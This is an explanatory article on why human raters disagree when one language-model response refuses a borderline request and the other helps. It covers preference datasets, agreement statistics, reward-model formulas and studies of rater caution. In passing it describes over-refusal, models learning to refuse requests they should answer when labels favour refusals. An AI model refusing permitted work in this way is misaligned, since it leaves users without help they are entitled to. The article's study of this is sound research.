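# Rater disagreement over refusing or answering borderline requests to language models

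## What raters compare when one response refuses and the other helps

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments. Raters read two responses to the same request and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. When a request is borderline, reasonable people disagree about whether a model should fulfil it, so one rater may prefer a refusal as responsible while another marks it down as useless. Such disagreement has three main explanations. Raters may have lasting differences in how cautious they want a model to be, they may have no settled view and answer differently from one occasion to the next, or they may interpret their instructions differently.

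### The life of a preference pair

In one borderline request, a user asks which concepts belong in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response apologises and declines. The other calls the question fascinating and begins to discuss the politics, sociology and psychology that the design would need. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these responses to illustrate disagreement over whether a model should comply or refuse. They come from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each with one request and two responses.

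Four raters judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. Two held a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another. Each rater picked the better response or declared a tie, said how clear the difference was, and compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For the video game, one response may well be more helpful and the other more harmless, but the rater still has to give an overall verdict.

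In a refusal pair, one response refuses, hedges or partly complies while the other helps. The pair is a split if raters prefer different responses, and a response's vote share is the fraction of raters who prefer it.

Suppose three of the four raters prefer the helpful response and one prefers the refusal. The refusal has 25% of the votes, but MultiPref's official label records only that the helpful response won. Zhang and colleagues describe such majority labels as standard practice. The *ResponseRank* experiments train on one of the four votes, drawn at random to imitate typical data collection, and a single vote cannot show that raters disagreed. The video game pair would have a one in four chance of entering the training data as a win for the refusal.

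For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA had three to five raters score each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Raters could also say that neither response was valid. The team kept the three votes closest together, discarded the pair if those votes differed by more than two points, and otherwise used their rounded average. Votes of −2, −2, 1, 2 and 3 would therefore give a score of 2, with two raters' clear preference for the first response dropped. Wang and colleagues reason that wide disagreement suggests the task is too subjective or some raters missed something important. They also removed potentially harmful or illegal requests before rating, so their data probably contain few refusal pairs.

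The developer next trains a reward model on the labels. This second model takes a request and a response and outputs a number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. If the reward model scores refusals above helpful answers whenever a game involves a coup, the language model will refuse more requests of that kind. It may over-refuse, which means refusing requests it should have answered.

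The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions built into it: that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. All three are harder to defend when one response refuses and the other helps.

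### Kinds of refusal and kinds of help

Models can do something other than refuse flatly or answer completely. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of response for a study of how 480 people react to refusals. The examples in the table apply these definitions to the video game request.

| Type | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | "I can't help with that." |
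| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because someone could use the same ideas outside a game." |
| Redirection | Declines but offers something related | "I can't design that game, but I can suggest some histories of failed revolutions." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and withholds the specific help | "Games of this kind usually combine strategy, resources and public opinion." |
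| Full compliance | Gives what the user asked for | "Track army loyalty, public anger and money, and let a general defect when loyalty drops below a third." |

Zheng and colleagues count everything short of full compliance as a form of refusal. It is clearer to reserve the word for responses that openly decline the request (direct refusals, explained refusals and redirections) and to treat partial compliance separately. By their definition, a partially compliant response includes no statement that anything was held back. A rater in a hurry could miss that the model had avoided the question and mistake the response for help, or for a poor attempt at it.

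Their requests also show why choosing between these types is hard. Zheng and colleagues pair one request, for effective ways to make fire without matches, with two backgrounds: a camper learning survival skills and a person who may need to burn evidence in a remote area. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the backgrounds, and human annotators checked them. A rater who sees only the request has to imagine who sent it, and two raters can imagine different people.

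### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It can flatter them. Two people who almost always prefer the helpful response will agree on most pairs even if they pick out the few refusals they like at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater makes each choice. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

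Suppose two raters compare the same 100 refusal pairs. Both prefer the helpful response in 90 pairs, only the first rater prefers the refusal in 5, and only the second does in the other 5. Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater prefers the helpful response 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If both raters instead preferred the helpful response in 85 pairs and the refusal in 5, with the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be about 0.44.

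These counts come from Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014), which studies yes-or-no judgments in general. In another of their cases, the raters use both answers about equally often and disagree on 15 of 100 items, so raw agreement is lower, at 85%, but kappa is higher, at 0.70. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat the low values as a defect of kappa and recommend a different measure, the B-statistic, which gives 0.895 for the first example. With refusals, though, the low kappa is informative. Whenever one of those two raters thought a refusal was better, the other disagreed, which the raw agreement of 90% does not show.

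Kappa also depends on which votes a dataset's makers keep, so a kappa from filtered data doesn't measure how much the raters originally disagreed. Using all the votes, Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They weighted it to penalise strong opposite preferences more than mild ones. Wang and colleagues used the same weighting but first removed outlying votes and the most disputed pairs, and they report 0.88 for HelpSteer2's preference data and 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Zhang's team inferred preferences in HelpSteer2 from separate helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues also credit their results to careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

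### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

The rewards of the two responses are r_A and r_B, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference r_A − r_B into the probability that a rater chooses response A. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1.1 in A's favor gives 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

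The formula gives each response one reward, the same for all raters. Every rater therefore has the same chance of preferring A, and any disagreement is random variation around a common judgment. A refusal might win 75% of the votes because each rater would choose it three times in four, or because three quarters of the raters would always choose it and the rest never would. Both cases correspond to a reward gap of 1.1. In practice, the size of the gap is also a poor guide to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models produce gaps about as large for pairs that raters disagree on as for pairs they agree on.

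### A model of a split

To tell such cases apart, a model of a vote needs terms for the person as well as the pair. Let a rater's lean be a number that is positive when the rater favours the refusal and negative when the rater favours the helpful response. The lean of rater i in pair j on occasion t is

lean_ijt = m_j + a_i + c_ij + e_ijt

- **m_j** is the pair's average pull. It is high if the request looks dangerous or the helpful response is bad, and it is the same for every rater.
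- **a_i** is the rater's lasting caution, a stable tendency to favour refusals, or to oppose them, across many requests.
- **c_ij** is the rater's stable reaction to this particular pair. A rater who is relaxed about most requests may object to games about coups every time. The term also includes a consistent personal reading of the guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters how to judge responses.
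- **e_ijt** is passing noise, such as tiredness or whichever consideration happened to come to mind.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents the published framework most similar to the model here. Both include a value that all labellers share, a labeller's stable tendency, a labeller's stable interpretation of an item, and momentary noise. Both also use a function to convert the underlying lean into a label. The framework has a separate term for an item's difficulty, which the simpler model here includes in m_j.

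*Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, makes the same division with criminal judges. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise, or a). A harsh judge may still be lenient on certain offences (pattern noise, or c), and any judge may decide differently on a bad day (occasion noise, or e). The book says pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

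Correlating raters' leans across two occasions can separate the terms. Suppose that a, c and e vary independently across raters, with variances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1. Many raters judge the video game pair twice, some weeks apart. Because m_j is the same for every rater, it adds nothing to the differences between them. Each rater has the same a and c both times, but a new e. The two sets of leans therefore share 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of their variance and correlate at 0.5. If the second pair is instead the one about making fire without matches, only a stays the same, and the correlation is 0.2.

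Raters normally report a choice rather than a number, which weakens both correlations. If the leans follow a normal distribution and m_j is zero, so that the votes divide evenly, a rater makes the same choice on the same pair about 67% of the time. The rater takes the same side on two different evenly balanced pairs about 56% of the time. Two different raters agree on either pair only half the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. The imaginary raters do so somewhat more often, at 33%.

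The vote share from a single round of voting doesn't show how the variance divides among a, c and e. With m_j at 0.5 and a total variance of 1, the refusal wins about 69% of the votes under any division. Measuring lasting caution (a) requires the same raters to judge many pairs. Separating a stable reaction to a pair (c) from passing noise (e) requires the same raters to judge the same pairs at least twice. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* states the same requirement for measuring private taste in voices. MultiPref's raters judged about 225 pairs each on average, which could in principle give an estimate of a. But four different people judged each pair, and c and e can't be separated without a second round from the same people.

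A large value of a can also mislead. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* warns that consistent differences between participants may come from response habits, such as how they use a rating scale. Choosing between two responses removes the effect of scale use, but other habits can still affect the choice. For example, direct refusals are short, so a rater who likes short answers would look cautious.

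There is also no universal split of disagreement among the terms. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews for four research funders, disagreement came mostly from pattern and occasion noise rather than from some reviewers being harsher than others. Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied much more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between labellers (0.09). When they counted only labels that people later rejected as their own mistakes, the variance between items fell to almost nothing and the variance between labellers rose to 1.41. The result depended heavily on what counted as the correct label, which is what raters dispute in borderline requests.

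Under the three explanations of splits, different terms should be large. If lasting attitudes to caution are the main cause, a should be large, and a rater's votes on some refusal pairs should help predict their votes on others. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute most disagreements to individual predilections, although a predilection that applies only to certain topics would belong in c. If many raters have no settled preference, e should be large. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot, or answer without having one, and such answers should change when the question is repeated.

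Disagreement caused by unclear instructions would appear mainly in c, but repeating the question cannot confirm or exclude this cause. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive", but the two will disagree with each other. Unclear instructions can also add to a, if a rater thinks the guidelines put safety first in every case and so favours refusals across the board, and to e, if a rater who cannot work out what the guidelines want reads them differently each time. Testing whether instructions are responsible therefore requires changing the instructions or asking raters how they understood them.

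## How often raters split on refusals

Zhang and colleagues found that raters had opposing preferences in 39% of the roughly 10,000 response pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Only a minority of these splits involve a refusal. Nobody appears to have published how often raters split when one response refuses and the other helps.

### Disagreement in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues say a pair of responses has diverging preferences if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so the team treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. For example, a pair counted as diverging if one rater gave the two responses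 5 and 3 and another gave them 3 and 4.

The definition leaves out pairs on which every preference is slight, but includes pairs on which one rater mildly disagrees with three confident ones. In a held-out sample of 500 MultiPref pairs, 178 (36%) diverged, but only 74 (15%) had significant preferences on both sides. In a HelpSteer2 sample of 576 pairs, the corresponding counts were 147 (26%) and 69 (12%).

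MultiPref's higher rate may reflect its larger number of raters per pair rather than deeper division among them, because each additional rater adds a chance to disagree. Suppose each rater independently has a 90% chance of choosing the better response. Three raters will split on 27% of pairs and four raters on 34%. MultiPref had four raters for every pair. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people rated each sample at first, and two more joined only if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average of 3.41 raters implies that this happened for about a fifth of samples.

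### Refusals among the splits

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The researchers collected no new judgments from raters, so the causes are their own reading of each pair.

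Four of the ten causes concern refusals.

| Cause | Example request | Share of MultiPref splits | Share of HelpSteer2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled arithmetic problem | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | Concepts for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | Why Latinos are "privileged" | 20% | 0% |

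Disagreement over one pair of responses can have several causes. The shares for all ten causes add up to 161% in MultiPref and 162% in HelpSteer2, or about 1.6 causes per pair. The most common cause in both datasets was verbosity (38% and 44%), meaning that raters wanted different amounts of detail.

The refusal labels probably overlap too. "Safety" and "capabilities" seem to describe why a model refused, while "comply versus refuse" and "refuse versus refuse" describe what raters were comparing. The two reasons and the two comparisons each total 4% in HelpSteer2, but in MultiPref the reasons total 20% and the comparisons 25%.

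Refusal pairs make up between 5% and 25% of the labelled MultiPref splits. The lower figure counts only splits labelled "comply versus refuse". The upper figure (5 + 16 + 4 = 25%) assumes that every safety and capabilities split is also a refusal pair and that none carries the "comply versus refuse" label. The examples of both types fit the definition. In the safety example, one response rejects physical discipline and the other begins to list acceptable forms of it. In the capabilities example, one response says the arithmetic problem is impossible to evaluate and the other attempts it. Some of these pairs have little to do with borderline requests, since a model should clearly do arithmetic if it can.

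All these percentages come from small samples. Every share in the table except the 5% is possible in a sample of 50, where 5% would be two and a half pairs. That figure may come from the larger sample of 100, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so. If it does represent 5 pairs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. For "refuse versus refuse", 20 out of 100 would give an interval of 13% to 29%. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are compatible with true shares of up to 4% if the sample was 100, or 7% if it was 50. These intervals allow only for chance in drawing the sample, and Zhang and colleagues' disagreements over labels add further uncertainty.

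### From the share of splits to the split rate

Under the narrow label, about 2% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs (5% of 39%), or roughly 200, would be splits between compliance and refusal. Replacing the 5% with its interval of 2% to 11% gives a range of about 80 to 440 pairs. In HelpSteer2, the share is about 1% (4% of 24%), or some 115 pairs.

It would be easy to conclude that refusals seldom divide raters. But the 5% is the share of splits that involve compliance and refusal, and it could be low simply because few pairs contain a refusal at all. The split rate is the share of refusal pairs on which raters split. Bayes' rule connects the two:

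P(split | refusal pair) = P(refusal pair | split) × P(split) / P(refusal pair)

For MultiPref, the first term on the right is about 0.05 and the second is 0.39. The answer depends heavily on the missing number, P(refusal pair), which is the share of refusal pairs among all pairs, whether or not raters split on them.

| Refusal pairs as a share of all pairs | Implied split rate for refusal pairs |
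|---|---|
| 2.5% | 78% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

Raters split on refusal pairs more often than on the average pair if those pairs make up less than 5% of the dataset, and less often if they make up more. With the broader figure of 25%, the threshold is 25% of the dataset. Because the refusal pairs' actual share of the dataset is missing, refusals could be among the most or the least divisive things raters see.

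The missing number should be fairly easy to get. For another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the "comply versus refuse" pairs among MultiPref splits whose requests came from one source. Running the same classifier on all the pairs, including those without a split, would supply both counts. But the classifier would have to be accurate. If 5% of pairs are refusal pairs, and it finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, nearly half of the pairs it flags will be mistakes. People aren't a perfect check either. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a response was a refusal only 82% to 90% of the time.

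A short literature search in December 2026 found no published figure for how often raters split on refusal pairs. Suitable data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgments of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, also tried two other datasets but could use neither. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same responses. HelpSteer2's standard release contains combined scores and doesn't identify the raters.

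The closest result comes from *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for training models to be both safe and helpful. Three crowdworkers compared pairs of responses to 50 randomly drawn requests from a safety benchmark, choosing response A, response B or a tie. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48. All three gave different answers on only one of the 50 pairs, but that count leaves out two-to-one splits. The team also didn't specifically look for pairs in which one response refused.

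Asking a language model to judge the pairs wouldn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt, which allowed ties, on MultiPref. The judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where raters diverged and 73% of those where they agreed.

### Where the requests come from

Some of MultiPref's requests come from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. HelpSteer2 took more than 95% of its requests from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Most of the rest were business tasks such as summarising a document. The difference in requests probably explains much of the contrast in the table of causes, where safety accounts for 16% of MultiPref's splits and none of HelpSteer2's.

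The share of splits that involve refusals can change with the mix of requests, even if raters are no more or less divided. Suppose raters split on 40% of pairs of every kind, and refusal pairs make up 1% of pairs for ordinary requests and 50% for requests written to provoke harm. In a dataset of ordinary requests, refusal pairs account for 1% of the splits. If a tenth of the requests are written to provoke harm, refusal pairs account for 5.9% of the splits, although raters still split on 40% of refusal pairs.

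HelpSteer2's guidelines may also have kept some disagreements out of the data. Raters marked each response as safe or unsafe separately from scoring its helpfulness, so a rater who found a helpful answer dangerous could record that without lowering its helpfulness score. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the helpfulness scores alone. The guidelines also settled one common question about capabilities by stating that declining for lack of internet access should score higher than making up facts.

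A refusal pair can arise only when one model refuses a request that another answers. MultiPref's responses came from six models available in 2024, and models with different refusal patterns would produce a different mix of pairs.

Neither dataset can show how often ordinary users would disagree about the refusals they meet. MultiPref includes provocative requests, and HelpSteer2 gives extra weight to unusual topics because Wang and colleagues sorted the requests into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. They also gave double weight to the most complex requests.

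### The most divisive WildBench prompts

Refusals were much more prominent when Zhang and colleagues looked for divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots. Of the 50 requests that ranked as most divisive, they found that 21 (42%) involved a disagreement between complying and refusing. People could reasonably interpret another 8 in different ways.

The ranking of these requests came from a reward model's predictions, not from raters' votes. The team trained the model on HelpSteer2 to predict how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. To score each request, the team multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5 and averaged the result over responses from five leading models. In tests on HelpSteer2, the reward model was only moderately good at finding disagreement. Given one pair on which raters diverged and one on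 which they agreed, it would rank the diverging pair as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula also gives most weight to splits between the lowest and highest scores. If half the raters would give a response 1 and the other half would give it 5, the product is 0.25, the highest possible. If the scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, it is only 0.04. A refusal that some people consider responsible and others useless fits the first pattern well. Disputes over length or formatting are far more common among HelpSteer2's splits, but they would rank lower if they moved scores by only a point or two. This may be why refusals figure in 42% of the top WildBench prompts, although "comply versus refuse" accounts for 4% of splits in the data that trained the reward model.

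The 42% applies only to the 50 requests at the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues didn't label the other 95% of WildBench, so there is no way to tell how unusual 21 out of 50 is. Not all the refusals were about safety. One of the three highest-ranked requests is to solve an integral shown in a linked image. One model answers, while another responds that it can't view images.

### What filtering removes

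HelpSteer2's standard release excludes about 10% of the original samples because even the three closest helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points. Zhang and colleagues restored those samples, so they count about 12,000 pairs instead of about 10,000. If raters split on every restored pair, the rate among the remaining pairs would be about 16% instead of 24%. The actual effect is probably smaller, since raters can disagree about how good a response is and still agree that it's the better of the two.

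This kind of filtering is likely to remove a larger share of splits over refusals than of other splits. Suppose 10 of 100 splits concern refusals and 90 concern style. Raters tend to give the refusals very high or very low scores, so the filter removes 8 of those 10 splits but only 30 of the other 90. Refusals then account for 2 of the 62 remaining splits, or 3% instead of 10%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes heavier filtering for a later release. Raters compared the two responses directly on the scale used in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has no zero. The same two-point limit on the three closest votes removed 10% of the pairs. The team dropped another 22% because the average vote rounded to zero, reasoning that such weak preferences might add noise to training. This left 7,118 pairs.

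Together, these rules remove every split among the votes the team kept. Two votes on opposite sides are within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any three votes that mix −1s and 1s average −⅓ or ⅓, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. Other splits disappear because the dissenting vote isn't among the three closest. Filtering alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

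## The view that splits express lasting attitudes to caution

Many researchers believe that raters disagree mostly because they weigh harm, personal freedom and offence differently, and that they bring the same priorities to each new request. On this view, most disputes are not mistakes that would justify discarding the pair. One rater thinks adults may explore how governments fall and prefers the helpful response about the coup game. Another thinks even a small chance of assisting a real plotter outweighs the value of a better game. A third finds the subject offensive. All three understood the request and each would cast the same vote next month, but a majority label would leave out at least one of their positions.

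### The case against treating splits as errors

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for this view in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They separate errors, such as a misread instruction or a careless click, from disagreement that reflects real differences in outlook. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but the real differences "cannot and should not be eliminated". *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. They argue that datasets should preserve these differences because they represent people's values, not only because they might improve a model.

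A model still has to do something when a request arrives. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but also records the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer could choose one default response to the coup game and keep a record of the votes against it, which a majority label discards.

The main evidence from preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who conclude that factors such as length, complexity and vague requests influence more than 75% of disagreements. Errors in the responses, which one rater may notice and another miss, appear in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. For refusals, they cite earlier research in which people's judgments of offensive language and socially acceptable behaviour varied with their background and identity.

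However, most of that 75% concerns style, and a rater with a sensible reason for a vote may still vote differently next week. Showing that a rater's caution is lasting requires many judgments by that rater.

### One hundred raters and 150 requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 requests for harmfulness. Differences between the raters' averages therefore can't be due to some people seeing worse requests.

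The team had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging in small steps from benign to harmful. In a series about guns, the mildest version asks for the legal steps to buy a gun, the middle version asks whether private sales with no questions asked are really untraceable, and the most harmful asks for a guide to smuggling. The team then used an algorithm to select 150 requests on varied subjects, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels.

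Raters imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful and accurate answer to each request. They scored the harm from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about trafficking children across borders, and relied on their own values for everything in between. The scores are therefore close to judgments of full compliance, but raters had no refusal to compare it with and did not say whether the model should answer.

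The intended harm levels correlated with people's ratings at 0.59. People disagreed most about requests with intended levels from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. One of the most disputed requests, which could come from a researcher or from someone in danger, asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

Part of this pattern would appear on any scale with fixed ends. Three plainly harmful requests that the team included as a check were rated 92 on average, so their standard deviation cannot exceed about 27 points, whereas with an average of 50 it could reach 50. People who were simply unsure would probably also disagree most about requests in the middle of the range.

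### What raters' traits explain

Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures, covering values, moral concerns, empathy and familiarity with AI. They condensed the psychological measures into three broad factors. They then used separate statistical models to estimate how much of the variance in ratings the requests and the raters' traits could explain.

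| Information in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 0.273 |
| Raters' traits | 0.023 |
| Raters' traits and the interactions between them | 0.069 |

Raters gave higher harm ratings if they had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often, and lower ones if they were male, liberal or more educated. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no significant effect on their own. Traits also interacted; for instance, political differences were larger in combination with experience of online toxicity.

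The traits explain only 2.3% of the variation, which seems like weak support for lasting attitudes. Li and colleagues reply that the traits still improve the model's fit substantially, and that they could never explain much because most of the variation lies between requests. The requests do differ greatly by design. But when the team replaced its named features with a language model's internal representation of each request, the explained share rose only to 39.1%, which they consider a practical upper bound for this kind of model. Much of the remaining variation could come from rater differences that the questionnaires missed, or from noise.

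The effects of particular traits are also less certain than they would be with 15,000 independent ratings, because the ratings come from only 100 people. As Li and colleagues describe them, the trait models adjust for differences between requests but not between individual raters, so they count 150 ratings from one graduate as 150 separate pieces of evidence about graduates. Ten irrelevant traits would, on average, account for about 10% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings by chance.

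### Predicting one rater at a time

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ratings from that person's other ratings. They gave language models 100 of the requests with one rater's scores and had them predict that rater's scores for the other 50. For comparison, they repeated the test with all raters' average scores in place of the individual's. The table gives the average error in predicting an individual's rating, as a fraction of the full scale.

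| Model and method | Individual's ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given example ratings | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4.1, given example ratings | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 0.311 | 0.361 |

A person's own ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict that person's other ratings much more than the group's averages did. Its error was 26.3 points out of 100 with no ratings and about 25 with the group's averages, which barely helped. Adding examples of the person's own ratings cut the error to about 20, a 23% reduction from the error with the group's averages.

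Predicting a person's ratings from their other ratings is a better test of lasting differences than predicting them from demographics. Someone's ratings of 100 requests can improve predictions of how they will rate 50 other requests only if they reflect something lasting about that person rather than momentary noise. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance whether age, politics or empathy is the trait that matters.

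Raters could instead be carrying over a habit of using the scale, such as giving the worst requests 70 instead of 100, which would not affect a choice between two responses. The ratings also came from a single task with a median length of 65 minutes, so a bad mood that day could affect all of a rater's scores.

Some of the consistency in a person's ratings also seems to depend on the subject. When the models received only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, they made better predictions if those ratings concerned requests similar to the new one, but this advantage disappeared with 50 ratings. When the models received average ratings instead, choosing similar requests made no consistent difference. This suggests that people have stable reactions to particular subjects (c in the model of a split) as well as any general level of caution (a).

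### Why demographics can miss caution

Individuals can differ widely in caution even when demographic effects are weak. If two equally large groups each have a standard deviation of 1 in caution and their averages differ by 0.3, group membership explains only about 2% of the variance. Two people chosen at random from the same group would differ by 1.13 on average, nearly four times the gap between the group averages.

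Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found a similar contrast with real ratings. They trained a language model to predict individual labels in five datasets, one of which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions, but adding an identification number for the rater improved them much more, because the model could learn that person's habits from their other labels. For raters who were not in the training data, neither addition improved predictions meaningfully over the text alone. The benefit from demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which worked like an identification number.

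Researchers may also be measuring the wrong traits. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

The safety ratings in that experiment come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each. Calling a reply unsafe is similar to saying that the chatbot should not have given it, although raters didn't compare it with a refusal or consider how useful it was. In the smaller of the dataset's two sets, 104 raters each judged all 350 conversations.

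In one conversation, a user proposes looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 marked this as unsafe, 35 marked it as safe, and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters considered it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. Yet across all 1,340 conversations in the two sets, race on its own did not clearly predict safety ratings, which suggests that a group can react strongly to one subject without being more cautious in general.

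Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, offer better evidence that individual differences persist. Using the larger DICES set, they gave a language model some of a person's ratings and tested how well it predicted that person's other ratings. These examples significantly improved its predictions, while demographics added little. Sorting raters into two types preserved 60% of the useful information in their past ratings. Eight types worked about as well as writing a separate profile of each person's values.

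The scoring rule could make a small difference in raters' readiness to answer yes look like a deep division over safety between cautious and permissive people. A conversation in the larger set counts as unsafe if a rater answers yes to any of 24 detailed questions. A rater with an independent 1% chance of answering yes to each question would mark 21% of conversations as unsafe, while one with a 4% chance would mark 62%.

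Quality control may have had the opposite effect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from the smaller set for poor work. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label, so someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe could have been removed along with the careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise requires more research.

In-house safety experts also labelled these 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the experts judged the conversation unsafe but most raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. But the experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying its rules rather than being more cautious themselves.

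### Three psychiatrists and OpenAI's public survey

Interviews can show whether raters have a reason for a consistent pattern in their ratings. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses on eight criteria, then interviewed them. The psychiatrists had practised scoring together for 90 minutes, but only about 27% of the variance in their scores came from differences between the responses. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about ones concerning attention disorders.

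One psychiatrist prioritized avoiding harm and gave the highest scores overall. Another worried that a safe response could be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Their disagreement resembles a dispute over refusals, since the first tolerated limited help that the second considered a failure.

The third psychiatrist, the strictest, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5 on a criterion about boundaries and disclaimers. The interview showed that this psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

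These differences are principled and consistent, although three people are too few to show how common they are. They also don't necessarily cause splits. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every response a 2 has no reason, on that criterion, to prefer one to another. The strict rule would affect a vote only if just one of the two responses contained the reminder.

Comparisons by ordinary people would be more relevant, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected them. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 requests, chosen because the ideal response may be subjective. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience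 and conspiracy theories.

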